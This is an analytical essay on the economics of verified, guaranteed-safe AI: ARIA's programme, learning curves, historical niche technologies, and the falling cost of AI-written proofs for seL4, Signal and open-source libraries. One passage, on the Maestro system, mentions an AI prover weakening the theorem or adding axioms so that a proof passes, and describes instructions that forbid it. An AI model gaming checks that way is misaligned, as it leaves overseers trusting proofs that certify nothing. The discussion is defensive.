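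Longterm Wiki lists Net AI's project, on the radio equipment that connects phones to a network, as active in spring 2026. An operator can save electricity by switching off transmitters when few people are using them, as long as it can still carry emergency calls. Without a proof that it can, the operator could cheaply leave a few more transmitters on. The proof is worth roughly the cost of the electricity those extra transmitters use, plus whatever the operator saves on checking.

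ARIA reports no production deployment by any first-phase team. This is unsurprising because ARIA cancelled the second phase, which would have funded a deployable product.

The cancellation is weak evidence against demand, because ARIA's stated reason was the speed of AI progress, not a lack of interested operators. But it ended the experiment before anyone learned whether a grid operator or drug company would take over the funding once the grant ran out. The eight cybersecurity projects have received £22 million, about four times the budget for the physical pilots, and the red team alone could apply for £2 million to £3 million. Verified software, which Dalrymple had left out because people already believed in it, has become the programme's first demonstration.

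Ammann still wants to reach energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, and she asks whether they will have improved enough to justify another call for applications in 2027, the year the programme is due to end. A team funded through that call would have little time to get a controller approved by an electricity regulator before ARIA's support ran out.

### Buyers who need a model of the world

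Demand from Amazon, Intel and blockchain firms is better evidence for the cybersecurity version of the niche route than for the version that starts with power grids, though it is often cited as demand for guaranteed-safe AI in general. Buyers of a verified program need to trust a description of the program and the computer, but buyers of a verified grid controller also need to trust a description of batteries, weather and customers, and have to keep paying to update it.

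Pramaana's plans show that one product can fall on both sides of this line. According to SiliconANGLE's *Pramaana Labs raises $27M to make AI prove its answers* (2026), the company is starting with tax, medical diagnosis, cybersecurity and financial compliance. In tax, the rules largely settle the answer. If the law says that a taxpayer with certain income and expenses owes £4,312, a proof from those rules and figures is nearly everything the taxpayer wants. In medicine, a system can prove that a diagnosis follows from a guideline and a list of symptoms, but the patient may still have a different disease. A hospital that wanted a guarantee about the patient would need a model of how diseases cause symptoms, with accurate error rates. SiliconANGLE describes the sectors as targets, so it is not yet clear which of them will buy.

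Aviation offers one of the closest precedents for verifying an automated decision-maker against physics. The US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. A computer works out this advice in advance by optimising against a probabilistic model of how aircraft meet. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues proved the conditions under which such advice is safe, given a model of how aircraft move, and found situations in which ACAS X's advice did not meet them. The work was useful because the aircraft model was explicit. But public money paid for the work, and airlines buy collision-avoidance equipment because regulators require it, so the case is better evidence for the value of a mandate than for a free market in guarantees.

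Mobileye's safety rules for self-driving cars are a more commercial example. Mobileye sells them to carmakers in a package with cameras, chips, software and maps, so it is hard to say how much less the carmakers would pay without the proof. They may value the rules mainly because the rules help show after a crash that the car was not to blame.

The evidence that customers will pay for verified learned controllers in power grids, drug supply and mobile networks consists mostly of public grants and stated needs, such as PSAL Oxford's claim about what keeps operators from adopting learned controllers. Evidence that an operator had paid for one verified controller from its own budget and then ordered a second would be much stronger, but neither the Oxford team nor ARIA names an operator that has done so.

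### When a general model is good enough

If a general model does the specialist task well enough, a niche supplier can also lose customers who would have paid. A 2023 comparison suggests that training a model for one profession may give only a brief advantage. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, by Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, reports that carefully designed prompts raised GPT-4's score on a set of medical exam questions to 90.2%. Google's Med-PaLM 2, which had been trained specifically for medicine, had scored 86.5%. Only the prompts adapted GPT-4 to the task, and they cost far less to write than a medical model costs to train.

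Xianzhi Li and colleagues found more mixed results in finance. GPT-4 correctly answered about 76% of a set of questions on company reports, compared with 43% for BloombergGPT, a model built for finance by the financial data company Bloomberg. But smaller models, each trained for a single task, still did better at picking out the names of people and companies in financial documents. Specialisation seems to work best where the task is narrow and labelled examples are plentiful, which is more true of batteries than of financial advice.

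Both comparisons involve models that their makers have long since replaced, and neither concerns proofs. The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad offers a more recent comparison that does. General-purpose reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems in ordinary mathematical prose. Harmonic's specialised system, Aristotle, also solved five, but wrote its solutions in Lean so that a program could check them. The general models had caught up in finding answers, but Harmonic could still offer machine-checkable proofs to customers who wanted certainty. Even that advantage may not last, since Claude produced its proofs about zlib without special training in theorem proving.

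In *Axiom Math*, Sacra expects the large AI companies to press their advantage over specialist companies. It argues that Google DeepMind can charge less for access to its models, and that OpenAI can offer proofs, code and ordinary text through one service. It also notes that OpenAI prioritises breadth over specialised theorem discovery, which leaves some room for a company like Axiom. This is an analyst's judgement rather than a measurement, but it is plausible because a customer who already pays for a general model may get its proofs at little extra cost.

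A general model could compete for a grid operator's business by writing a conventional controller, testing it in thousands of simulated storms, and giving the engineer a readable report on every failure. That is a more likely rival than a chatbot that decides every five minutes how much diesel to burn. It wouldn't provide a guarantee, but it would reduce the risk and the cost of review, as in the middle column of the table. Nobody seems to have published a fair comparison between such a controller and a verified one on the same grid. Running one would be among the best ways for a supplier to convince buyers.

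A supplier's exposure to competition from the largest AI companies depends on what it owns. If its main asset is a better proof-finding model, it competes with them directly. A supplier that has ten years of battery fault records, an approved installation and a contract that makes it liable for errors is less threatened by a new model, and can rent that model to write its own proofs. Customers may be paying for the records and the liability as much as for the proofs.

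General progress therefore lowers both what a buyer will pay for a guarantee and what a supplier spends to provide it. On the island, the better general model reduced the ten-year ceiling to £650,000, while each additional controller cost £800,000. The market survives if the same model cuts the supplier's cost by nearly a fifth. If the utility also comes to trust the general model overnight, the ceiling falls to £350,000, and the supplier has to save more than half. Making the proof free would not save that much, because most of the £800,000 goes on the demand forecast, the talks about the reserve and other local work.

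## What earlier technologies show about niches and falling costs

The island supplier keeps its market only if its costs fall at least as fast as the price its customer will pay. Many manufacturers have been in this position, and in some industries costs have fallen with surprising regularity. In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of building a given model of aeroplane dropped by about a fifth each time the total number built doubled. Economists call this Wright's law:

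$$C = C_1 Q^{-b}$$

Here $Q$ is the number of units made so far, $C_1$ is the cost of the first unit, and $C$ is the cost of the latest unit. Each doubling of $Q$ multiplies the cost by $2^{-b}$, so the learning rate is $1 - 2^{-b}$. Wright's 20% learning rate corresponds to a $b$ of about 0.32.

Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If the first island controller cost £2 million and that percentage were 20%, the second would cost £1.6 million, the fourth £1.28 million and the eighth £1.02 million. By the 32nd, the cost would have fallen by two-thirds. After the 512th, the company would have to sell another 512 to cut the cost by a further 20%. A niche could therefore be useful for a new technology because a few dozen buyers can pay for the early doublings, which cut the cost by the same percentage as later ones. This depends on sales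 causing the fall in cost, which Wright's law doesn't establish.

### How a curve can mislead

Cheaper products sell more, so falling costs can cause rising sales instead of the reverse. Costs also fall for reasons unrelated to a product's own sales, such as better steel or faster computers. The economist William Nordhaus built a small model of these effects in 2014. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer use it in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (2020) to explain why it is hard to tell how much sales lower costs.

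Suppose that a product's cost falls at a rate $a$ each year whatever happens, and that production experience lowers it further with a true exponent $b$. Every 1% cut in price raises sales by $\varepsilon$%, and demand would grow at a rate $d$ even at a constant price. An analyst who fits Wright's law to the resulting figures will find this exponent instead of $b$:

$$\hat{b} = \frac{a + bd}{a\varepsilon + d}$$

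Now suppose experience has no effect on costs, so that $b = 0$. Costs still fall by 5% a year, a 1% price cut brings 1% more sales, and demand grows by another 10.5% a year for reasons unrelated to price. Total output then doubles about every four and a half years, during which costs fall by 20%. The analyst finds $\hat{b} = 0.05/0.155 \approx 0.32$ and reports the same learning rate as Wright. A government that trusted this curve and bought ten years' worth of the product in advance would have a large stock of goods, but the purchase would not have lowered the cost.

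Adding time to the statistical analysis alongside cumulative output usually doesn't solve this problem, because the output of most successful products grows by a fairly steady percentage each year. The logarithm of cumulative output then rises in almost a straight line over time, so researchers can't tell from the data which of the two lowered the cost.

### Experience and time in the Second World War

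To separate the effect of cumulative output on costs from the effect of time, a researcher needs products whose output rose and fell for reasons other than price. Lafond and colleagues found hundreds in the American arms industry of the Second World War. Defence spending grew almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the armed forces ordered what the fighting required. In March 1942 the War Production Board dropped price from its criteria for placing contracts. Orders later levelled off and shrank, so cumulative output didn't grow at a steady rate.

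Monthly production of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of labour per car kept falling. Ford would have lost its labour savings when production slowed if they had come only from running the plant at full speed. An earlier study of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant found that productivity stopped improving when production slowed, but Lafond and colleagues did not find this pattern across their larger sample.

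They analysed three sets of records. The learning rates in this table follow from their estimated exponents:

| Records | Coverage | Learning rate, ignoring time | Learning rate, allowing for time | Share of cost fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 152 series, mostly for aircraft | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Cost per unit, early and late in the war | 523 military products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
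| Contract prices | Seven branches of the War Department | 12% | 7% | 54% |

The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reports that experience and general progress contributed to falling costs in "roughly similar proportions". This supports the niche route, since it is some of the best evidence that buying a product makes it cheaper. It also means that an ordinary learning curve overstates how much sales alone reduce costs. If half of a 20% learning rate comes from general progress over time, a company that doubles its output tomorrow cuts its cost by about 11% rather than 20%. To cut costs tenfold through sales alone, it would need about 20.6 doublings instead of 10.3.

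Individual products differed widely from the averages. Prices paid by the Quartermaster Corps, which bought common goods such as clothing, rose during the war, and the researchers left the Corps out of their main analysis of contract prices. When they allowed each remaining branch its own time trend, the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, though the margins of error were wide. The results for labour hours were much more robust. Experience in this study also includes any research and investment that grew along with production, not only workers getting better at their jobs.

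The experience that cut costs was mostly experience with the same product. Lafond and colleagues tested whether a product became cheaper as total war production grew, and found no consistent effect. They also cite research on memory chips, in which experience with one generation helped with the next in only two of seven cases. Most wartime factories mass-produced fixed designs, whereas a company that goes from grids to insulin pumps changes the design every time.

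### Solar cells

Solar cells followed the niche route about as closely as any technology has. They were first used in the late 1950s on a satellite, where grid power was unavailable. They were competitive in space even when their electricity cost more than $200 per kilowatt-hour, at least a thousand times the American wholesale price (Nemet 2012, *Solar Photovoltaics*). The US space programme and the Department of Defense accounted for more than half of the world market in the 1960s and 1970s. The cells then spread to telephone relay stations, houses far from the grid, calculators and watches. *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (Nemet 2019) describes a sequence of niches, each larger than the last and with customers willing to pay less. This route worked partly because solar cells are useful at any size, and the largest installations are a billion times larger than the smallest.

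The experience manufacturers gained from these sales explains less of the fall in cost than Wright's law would suggest. Nemet attributes almost all of the fall in module costs over three decades to a hundredfold increase in factory size, a doubling of efficiency and cheaper silicon, and finds that learning by doing played a "rather small role". Manufacturers of commercial cells achieved only six of the sixteen record improvements in laboratory efficiency since 1980, and universities and government laboratories achieved the other ten. The industry also took surplus silicon from chipmakers, wire saws from tyre manufacturing and screen printing from lithography.

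The niches kept the solar industry alive. From the mid-1980s to the late 1990s, energy was cheap and governments had lost interest in alternatives, but people still wanted calculators and relay stations, so manufacturers survived and grew until governments created much bigger markets. Japan began a rooftop subsidy in 1994, and in 2000 Germany introduced a guaranteed price for solar electricity, which quadrupled the market according to Nemet's *Guest Contribution* (2019). German firms developed equipment that automated production, and Chinese entrepreneurs used such methods on a huge scale.

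Nemet estimated that by 2019 solar modules had become more than 10,000 times cheaper than in 1957. Seven years earlier, he had put the fall since the 1950s at a factor of 100. Prices dropped a lot in between, but by far less than a factor of 100, so the two estimates must have different starting points. At a 20% learning rate, a hundredfold fall takes 21 doublings of cumulative production and a 10,000-fold fall takes 41. Starting from a single unit, 41 doublings come to more than two trillion units, which is plausible for something sold by the watt but impossible for grid controllers.

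Solar power also took six decades to become cheap. Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI who are worried about a dangerous rival technology can't wait that long. Nemet treats the slowness as a problem to solve before anyone copies solar's approach, and he warns that not every technology has natural niches that survive without government support.

### Chips for missiles and spacecraft

Integrated circuits went through the same stages in less than a decade. The first ones were slow and cost many times as much as the separate transistors they replaced, but they were small, light and used little power. The Computer History Museum's *1962* describes a demonstration machine for the US Air Force in which 587 integrated circuits did the work of 8,500 separate components. NASA's Apollo programme used 200,000 chips, at $20 to $30 each, in its guidance computers. By 1965 the Minuteman II nuclear missile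 programme had overtaken Apollo as the largest customer.

The US government bought essentially every integrated circuit sold in 1962 but only a tenth by 1978, according to Mowery's *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (2011). He argues that military orders gave manufacturers the production experience to cut costs until chips were cheap enough for commercial buyers. He cites the economist John Tilton's estimate that costs fell by 20–30% with each doubling of cumulative output.

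Tilton's sales figures make it possible to check this and to see how much of the work the niche did:

| Year | Average price | Total sales | Government share | Chips sold so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $50 | $4 million | 100% | 0.08 million |
| 1964 | $18.50 | $41 million | 85% | 2.8 million |
| 1966 | $5.05 | $148 million | 53% | 42 million |
| 1968 | $2.33 | $312 million | 37% | 244 million |

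The last column divides each year's sales by that year's average price and adds up the results. Cumulative output doubled between eleven and twelve times from 1962 to 1968, and the price fell by about 23% per doubling. Five of those doublings came by the end of 1964, while the government was still buying almost everything. They required just over 1% of the chips made by 1968 and cost the government around $54 million. The niche argument is strongest here, because a fairly small number of demanding customers paid for nearly half of the doublings.

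From about 1965, falling prices were attracting commercial customers, so growth in sales may have been partly a result of falling prices rather than their cause. This matters less for the early years, because missile designers bought chips to save weight and did not wait for prices to fall.

Government research grants mattered less than government purchases. The US military paid for little of the work behind Texas Instruments' first integrated circuit, and Mowery compares the prospect of a large order to a prize. Noyce, who ran the semiconductor division of Fairchild, another pioneer, wrote in *Integrated circuits in military equipment* that $2 million of initial government spending had led to about $100 million of research and development, much of it paid for by companies. He thought the military's other great contribution was a waiting market that gave suppliers a reason to set up production.

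Chips could sell beyond their niche because commercial customers wanted much the same thing as Apollo and Minuteman. Apollo's computer used a single standard type of circuit, a simple logic gate that engineers could use to build any computer. Minuteman's designers ordered 22 custom circuits from Texas Instruments, but the company could apply what it learned from making them to chips for other customers.

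The Pentagon was much less successful when it tried to lead the industry again in the 1980s. Its programme for very high-speed chips produced working devices, but the government restricted their commercial use so that the Soviet Union couldn't copy them. Intel refused to take part and developed its own advanced processor. By 1988, only one aircraft was receiving equipment with the new chips. A defence agency that buys verified AI may want similar secrecy, and a supplier that agrees to it could lose the right to use its best tools elsewhere.

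### Reactors from submarines

A technology can also move from a niche into the general market without being the best choice there. Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the reactor and helps to control it. The US Navy chose this design for submarines in the early 1950s because the reactor had to be compact. Navy engineers then led the construction of America's first full-scale civilian nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. It opened in 1957 with a reactor derived from the naval programme.

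The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that this head start explains much of the design's later dominance. Britain and France had developed gas-cooled reactors and Canada a heavy-water reactor, and some engineers considered these better for power stations. But by the time they were ready to compete widely, American companies had years of experience with light water, and utilities could see working examples. Cowan argues that the designs never competed on equal terms, because each early order gave light water an advantage in winning the next. His argument doesn't depend on whether another design would have been cheaper.

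Verification could go the same way. If the first buyers want proofs about login servers, toolmakers will write languages and libraries for verifying programs, whose behaviour engineers can describe exactly. A hospital that later needs a model of an uncertain disease may find that every trained specialist and cheap tool works with exact descriptions. The niche would have succeeded commercially but made the harder problem of modelling uncertain systems less convenient to work on. If the first buyers wanted grid controllers instead, toolmakers would build tools for physics and probability. This is one reason ARIA's move to cybersecurity matters, even if it was the right decision.

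Light-water reactors also show that experience doesn't always lower costs. Arnulf Grubler studied France, which had almost ideal conditions: a single state-owned utility, a centralised programme, stable regulation and 58 reactors of a few related designs. He reported in 2010 that the real cost of building each kilowatt of capacity more than tripled between the earliest reactors and the latest, which he called negative learning by doing.

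Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque revisited the question a few years later with figures from the French national auditor. They found a much smaller cost increase. Costs fell when the builders repeated a reactor of the same size and type, and rose when they moved to a larger model. Grubler was right that the programme as a whole became more expensive, but probably because the French kept changing what they built, rather than because practice made them worse at building it.

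Safety technology is especially prone to this problem because customers demand more as they learn what can go wrong. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American regulators required changes to reactors already under construction. Similarly, once the engineers in the island example know that their battery gauge is faulty, they will want every later proof to cover gauge errors. The tenth controller may then be worth its higher cost, but a chart of cost per controller would still show negative learning.

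### Niches that led nowhere

Expert systems are probably the closest precedent in AI. These programs, popular in the 1980s, drew conclusions from hundreds or thousands of rules that programmers had got from interviews with specialists. They found a real niche at the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation, which used one called XCON to check that customers' orders included all the right parts and estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year.

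Companies had trouble using the method more widely because each new subject needed its own rules, and somebody had to interview specialists to get them. Researchers at Stanford University could remove the medical rules from MYCIN, their expert system for infections, and reuse the remaining program for other subjects, but they still needed new rules for each one. XCON had more than 6,000 rules by 1987, and its maintainers expected to change about half of them every year as Digital's products changed. Tools for building expert systems got cheaper, but this barely helped with the interviews. The reusable program resembles a proof-checker, and the rules resemble a world model.

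The market for specialised AI hardware, by contrast, collapsed. Companies such as Symbolics sold computers designed for Lisp, a programming language that many AI researchers used. These machines improved, but so did the general-purpose workstations of companies with far larger markets. By the late 1980s a workstation could run Lisp well enough at a much lower price.

Verification has also had a failed niche. In 1983 the US Department of Defense published a scale for grading computer security. The top grade, A1, required a formal specification of the system's design and a proof that the design obeyed a security policy, but not a proof about every line of code. The department hoped that manufacturers would build such systems for the government and then sell them to everyone else.

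Digital spent most of the 1980s developing a security kernel for its VAX computers, designed to earn the A1 security grade. The kernel let several operating systems share one machine without leaking secrets to each other, and it performed well enough for the developers to do much of their own work on it. Digital tested it with customers but cancelled it in 1990, before it went on sale or completed its evaluation. The company expected few orders because export controls restricted foreign sales and many government offices preferred cheaper systems with a lower grade and more features, even though the government had originally asked for the high grade.

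A few other systems earned an A1 rating, beginning with Honeywell's SCOMP in the mid-1980s, but none became a common operating system. Each was a specialized product for a small market, and evaluation could take years while ordinary computers got faster and gained new features. A supplier of verified controllers could fall behind in the same way if approval takes longer than the useful life of the AI model it wants approved.

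### Standard parts and custom work

The successes had several things in common that the failures mostly lacked:

| Technology | Standard unit | Many repetitions | Same product for niche and general market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar cells | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from size and packaging |
| Integrated circuits | Mostly | Yes | Mostly; at least the production process |
| Light-water reactors | Only within one model | Dozens | Partly; submarines and power stations differ |
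| Expert systems | The program, not the rules | Of the program only | No |
| A1 operating systems | No | Very few | In principle, but ordinary buyers wanted other features |

Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt offered an explanation of such differences in 2020. They classified energy technologies by how complex their design is and how much suppliers have to customise them for each site or user. They expect costs to fall fastest for simple, standard products and slowest for complex, customised ones. Solar modules and LED lamps are simple and standard, so manufacturers repeat the same steps constantly and can try out an improvement within weeks. A nuclear power station has many interacting parts, and its builders must adapt it to local ground conditions and regulations. They get few chances to practise, and what they learn may not apply at the next site. Wind turbines fall in between.

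Guaranteed-safe AI contains both kinds of work. A proof-checker is even more standard than a solar cell. World models and specifications are closer to a nuclear power station, because they contain a lot of local detail and an error in one part can invalidate the rest. Proof search falls in between, since every theorem is new but the methods carry over reasonably well.

Suppose that half the cost of a controller is standard work with a 20% learning rate, and half is custom work with a 5% learning rate. After ten doublings, the standard half has fallen to about a ninth of its original cost and the custom half to 60%. The whole controller then costs 35% of what it did originally, and custom work makes up 85% of that, so further progress on the standard part can cut the total by at most 15%.

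Solar power had this problem. As modules became cheaper, wiring, mounting and installation made up a growing share of the cost. Nemet describes learning about installation as local, whereas module production is global. In the United States a complete system still cost $6,200 per kilowatt in 2010, down from over $10,000 in 1998. But custom work can get cheaper too. A study of the 1990s found that non-module costs fell about as fast as module costs, and that installation, wiring and mounting costs fell even faster. Installers found ways to make each job more like the last. A company could similarly standardize its world model by persuading twenty islands to buy the same battery and accept the same fifteen-minute reserve.

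When Wright's law is applied to verification, it should count the different components a team has verified, not the copies sold, even for mass-produced devices. A single model of an insulin pump's motor covers every pump of that type, and a verified login server can protect millions of machines. Selling a million copies of that server spreads the cost of its proof over a million customers, which may make it very cheap for each of them, but its developers have practised proving only one server and must verify something else to improve. ARIA's eight-week cycles are useful for this reason, since a team that verifies a new component each cycle gets about six rounds of practice a year, however many customers it has.

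### When the rival learns too

Even a steep learning curve doesn't ensure that a technology catches up, because its competitor may have one as well. Suppose a verified system costs ten times as much as an unverified one, and both have a learning rate of 20%. For every doubling of the verified system's output, the rival's output doubles $r$ times. After $n$ doublings of the verified system, the ratio of their costs is:

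$$\text{cost ratio} = 10 \times \frac{0.8^{\,n}}{0.8^{\,rn}} = 10 \times 0.8^{(1-r)n}$$

The two systems cost the same when this ratio reaches 1:

| Rival's doublings for each doubling of the verified system | Doublings the verified system needs | Units, starting from one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the rival stands still) | 10.3 | About 1,300 |
| ¼ | 13.8 | About 14,000 |
| ½ | 20.6 | About 1.6 million |
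| ¾ | 41.3 | About 2.7 trillion |
| 1 | The gap never closes | No number is enough |

If the rival's costs stayed fixed, a niche of about a thousand buyers would be nearly enough for the verified system to catch up. If the rival doubles its cumulative sales half as often as the verified system does, the verified system needs more than a million sales, and there are far fewer power grids than that. If the rival doubles its sales more often, the verified system becomes more expensive relative to the rival every year, even though both become cheaper.

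General progress that makes both systems cheaper by the same percentage leaves their cost ratio unchanged. The verified system can catch up only if its costs fall by a larger percentage, for example through a better learning rate. If the rival's costs fell by 10% per doubling instead of 20%, and both doubled equally often, the verified system would need nearly 20 doublings to catch up.

New products have the advantage of needing few sales to double their cumulative output. A company with ten controllers in service needs to sell only ten more, whereas a company with a hundred million users needs another hundred million. Solar power had this advantage over its main rivals, coal and gas plants, which were already so common that their cumulative output took decades to double. The makers of Lisp machines instead competed with workstations, which were improving quickly and selling in much greater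 numbers. Unverified AI is growing rapidly, so it looks far more like the workstations than like coal.

The calculation treats the two systems as separate products, but a verified controller may contain the same kind of AI as its rival. Suppose the rival costs £1 million, and the verified system is the same AI plus a £9 million guarantee. When the AI gets cheaper, the supplier of the verified system also pays less for it, much as solar manufacturers once benefited from buying chipmakers' surplus silicon. If the cost of the guarantee falls by 20% with each doubling, it will be just under £1 million after ten doublings. A buyer who values the guarantee at more than that will choose the verified system, even though the rival is still cheaper.

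## What has made proofs and world models cheaper so far

Verifying some kinds of software has already become much cheaper. In 2009, it took about half a person-day to verify each line of the seL4 kernel, which comes to £250 at £500 a day. By September 2026, researchers who verified cryptographic code put their cost at a few dollars a line. Models of power grids have also become cheaper, but by much less, and mainly because engineers got better measurements.

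### Proofs before AI

Gerwin Klein and colleagues spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, about 9 on proof tools, libraries and methods and 11 on the proof about the kernel itself. With the tools already built, they expected the proof for a similar kernel to take 6 person-years. That is still nearly three times as much work as designing and writing seL4, which took a little over 2 person-years.

The proof of the seL4 kernel has 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, a ratio of 23 to 1. It shows that the kernel does only what its formal specification allows, assuming the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code work correctly. For CompCert, a verified C compiler from the same period, the ratio was 8 to 1, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). These ratios are only a rough guide to effort, because a line can hold much more reasoning in one proof language than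 in another.

Daniel Matichuk and colleagues, including Klein, looked for a better predictor in 2015. They measured 15,018 lemmas from the seL4 proofs and two other large verification projects. The length of a proof depended on the size $s$ of the formal statement, counting the definitions it relied on, and the relationship was quadratic:

$$\text{lines of proof} \approx k s^2$$

A statement twice as large therefore needs about four times as much proof. Earlier work by the same group had found that effort grows in proportion to proof length, so the labour quadruples too. Engineers can halve the proof by splitting a property into two independent parts of equal size, which together need only $2k(s/2)^2 = ks^2/2$ lines. The data cover only software, but if the same rule holds for grid controllers, a detailed world model takes work to write and also lengthens the proofs, because its definitions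 make every theorem about the controller larger.

Engineers in DARPA's HACMS programme, which began in 2012, saved effort by proving less. They moved the software of Boeing's Little Bird helicopter onto the seL4 kernel, which kept unverified programs, such as the one for the camera, in a separate compartment. A red team that started with control of that compartment couldn't break out and reach the flight controls in six weeks, though taking over the helicopter had been fairly easy before the conversion. Nobody had to repeat the 20 person-years of work on the kernel's proof, because it holds whatever programs run on top.

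Better tools also helped. In 2015 Chris Hawblitzel and colleagues at Microsoft reported that they had built and verified two distributed systems (programs that run on many machines at once) in 3.7 person-years. They used Dafny, a language that passes routine proof steps to an automatic solver. The systems had about 5,100 lines of code, so the work took 0.16 person-days a line. That is a third of the figure for seL4, even though it includes the time spent writing the programs. The systems are too different for an exact comparison, but a threefold improvement in six years was not enough to make verification a routine purchase.

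### How AI learned to write proofs

Help Net Security's *Researchers develop technique to prevent software bugs* (2024) describes an early attempt to have a language model write whole proofs. Emily First and colleagues built Baldur by taking Minerva, a Google model trained on ordinary text and 118 gigabytes of mathematics, and training it further on Isabelle, the proof language of seL4. If the checker rejected a proof, Baldur received the error message and tried again. Together with an older tool called Thor, it proved nearly 66% of the test theorems, compared with 57% for Thor alone.

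Special training soon became less important. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a verification expert says he was surprised that Claude Code, a general coding agent, could complete many complex proof steps by itself, though it still needed him to guide the work as a "project manager".

Benchmark scores have risen quickly since then. Verina is a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean. When it was introduced in 2025, the best general model tested proved only 3.6% of the programs correct with one attempt per task. Logical Intelligence now reports 100% for its own prover and 96.8% for Harmonic's Aristotle in *Aleph Prover*. On 100 tasks from real software, the company reports 94% for its prover, 69% for Aristotle and 65% for Gemini 3 Pro, which puts Google's general model within four points of a specialised prover. These are a vendor's figures about its own product and a rival's, so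 buyers should want someone else to repeat the tests.

A high score is worthless if the AI can change the theorem to something easier. *Maestro* (2026), which describes a team of AI agents for writing proofs, guards against this in its instructions to the agent that writes the program. That agent may edit only the marked parts of the file and must not change the specification or the theorem. It may not add axioms, because a later agent could use them to assume what it was supposed to prove. It also may not make the program slower just to simplify the proof, which human verifiers are often tempted to do.

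Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore has provided one of the few comparisons of the same job with and without AI. He verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts. The checker stops a program from using the same piece of data in conflicting ways. According to Lean, the work took 39,000 lines and 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. That would make it four or five times faster, but nobody did the job twice to test the estimate. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled the routine cases, while people still had to supply the new ideas. The reasoning about calls from one function to another took two days.

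The savings seem to be greater when people first build tools and write instructions for the AI. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) covers several standard algorithms, including the hash function SHA-3 and ML-KEM, an encryption method meant to resist quantum computers. AI agents, at first running on Claude Opus 4.6, proved about 5,100 theorems in 125,000 lines. The researchers wrote automation and detailed instructions for the agents, which kept most proofs short, with only 14 exceeding 500 lines. They estimate that verification from scratch costs a few dollars per line of the program, though the figure varies a lot with the algorithm and the model.

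This price doesn't apply to all software. Cryptographic algorithms have exact published standards, and the language used here, Rust, already excludes many of the memory errors that a proof about C has to rule out.

### Signal, verified several times

For years, specialists have been verifying parts of the messaging app Signal's encryption protocol, which WhatsApp also uses. The verification company Cryspen describes in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* how it began in 2023 with PQXDH, the procedure by which two phones agree on their first secret key. Cryspen later worked with Signal on a new feature from the start of the design through to the code.

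Inc. Russia reports that a university researcher named Sun and her colleagues built an AI tool that verified Signal's protocol in half a day for less than $500. A similar job had taken three specialists five months. At £500 a day each, their work would have cost about £140,000, more than 300 times as much.

That ratio compares experts' wages with the cost of running a finished tool, and leaves out the time Sun's team spent building it. Inc. Russia doesn't say who checked the specification, what remained unproved, or whether the two jobs covered the same properties. If the AI started from specifications that the specialists had spent months writing, much of their work was still necessary. The result is best read as evidence that proof search has become cheap.

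Google DeepMind announced a larger project in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the company's system, AlphaProof Code, works on the compiled program that the processor runs, so the proof also covers mistakes introduced by the compiler. AI agents first described in Lean how the processor's instructions, memory and Linux behave. People and agents then wrote specifications for the encryption and 1.2 million lines of reasoning about the protocol. Another 5.3 million lines show that the compiled program matches the specifications.

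The work took four weeks. Experts reviewed every specification, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), and agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to recheck. To test the method, the researchers put two old bugs back into the program, and in both cases the system proved that the altered version was insecure. This tested the specifications as well as the prover, because a specification that was too weak would have allowed the bugs.

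DeepMind proved that messages stay confidential and authenticated, and that some protection remains or returns after an attacker temporarily compromises a device. Libnanews' *Signal* points out that the proof assumes the basic cryptographic components are sound, and that it doesn't certify the whole app or every phone. People also have to trust about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description, which is three times the length of the seL4 kernel.

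UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* adds that the company didn't disclose the cost, and that Signal's earlier verification work made the project faster. Without a budget or headcount, four weeks can't be converted into a price per line. The researchers say that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications."

### One modest property for 123 libraries

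In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Keane Lucas and colleagues report that they and the start-up Theorem avoided most of that effort by having Claude prove the same kind of property for 123 open-source libraries.

They began with fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already had such tests for all these libraries. Claude rewrote them as formal specifications and proved, for 239 entry points, that the program finishes normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed built-in check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) puts the input limit at 64 megabytes. A fuzz test could try only a tiny fraction of the inputs below that size.

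Claude also found bugs that had survived years of testing, and fixed them before formally verifying the programs. One, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of around 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. A fuzz test that uses mostly small inputs for speed would probably never trigger it.

The total in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) works out to about 750,000 lines for each entry point, nearly four times the length of the entire seL4 proof, for a much weaker property. Length was a decent measure of labour when people wrote proofs by hand, but an AI can write very long proofs at little cost, so the line count doesn't indicate the price. The proof checker Rocq verified all the proofs, so people didn't have to check them.

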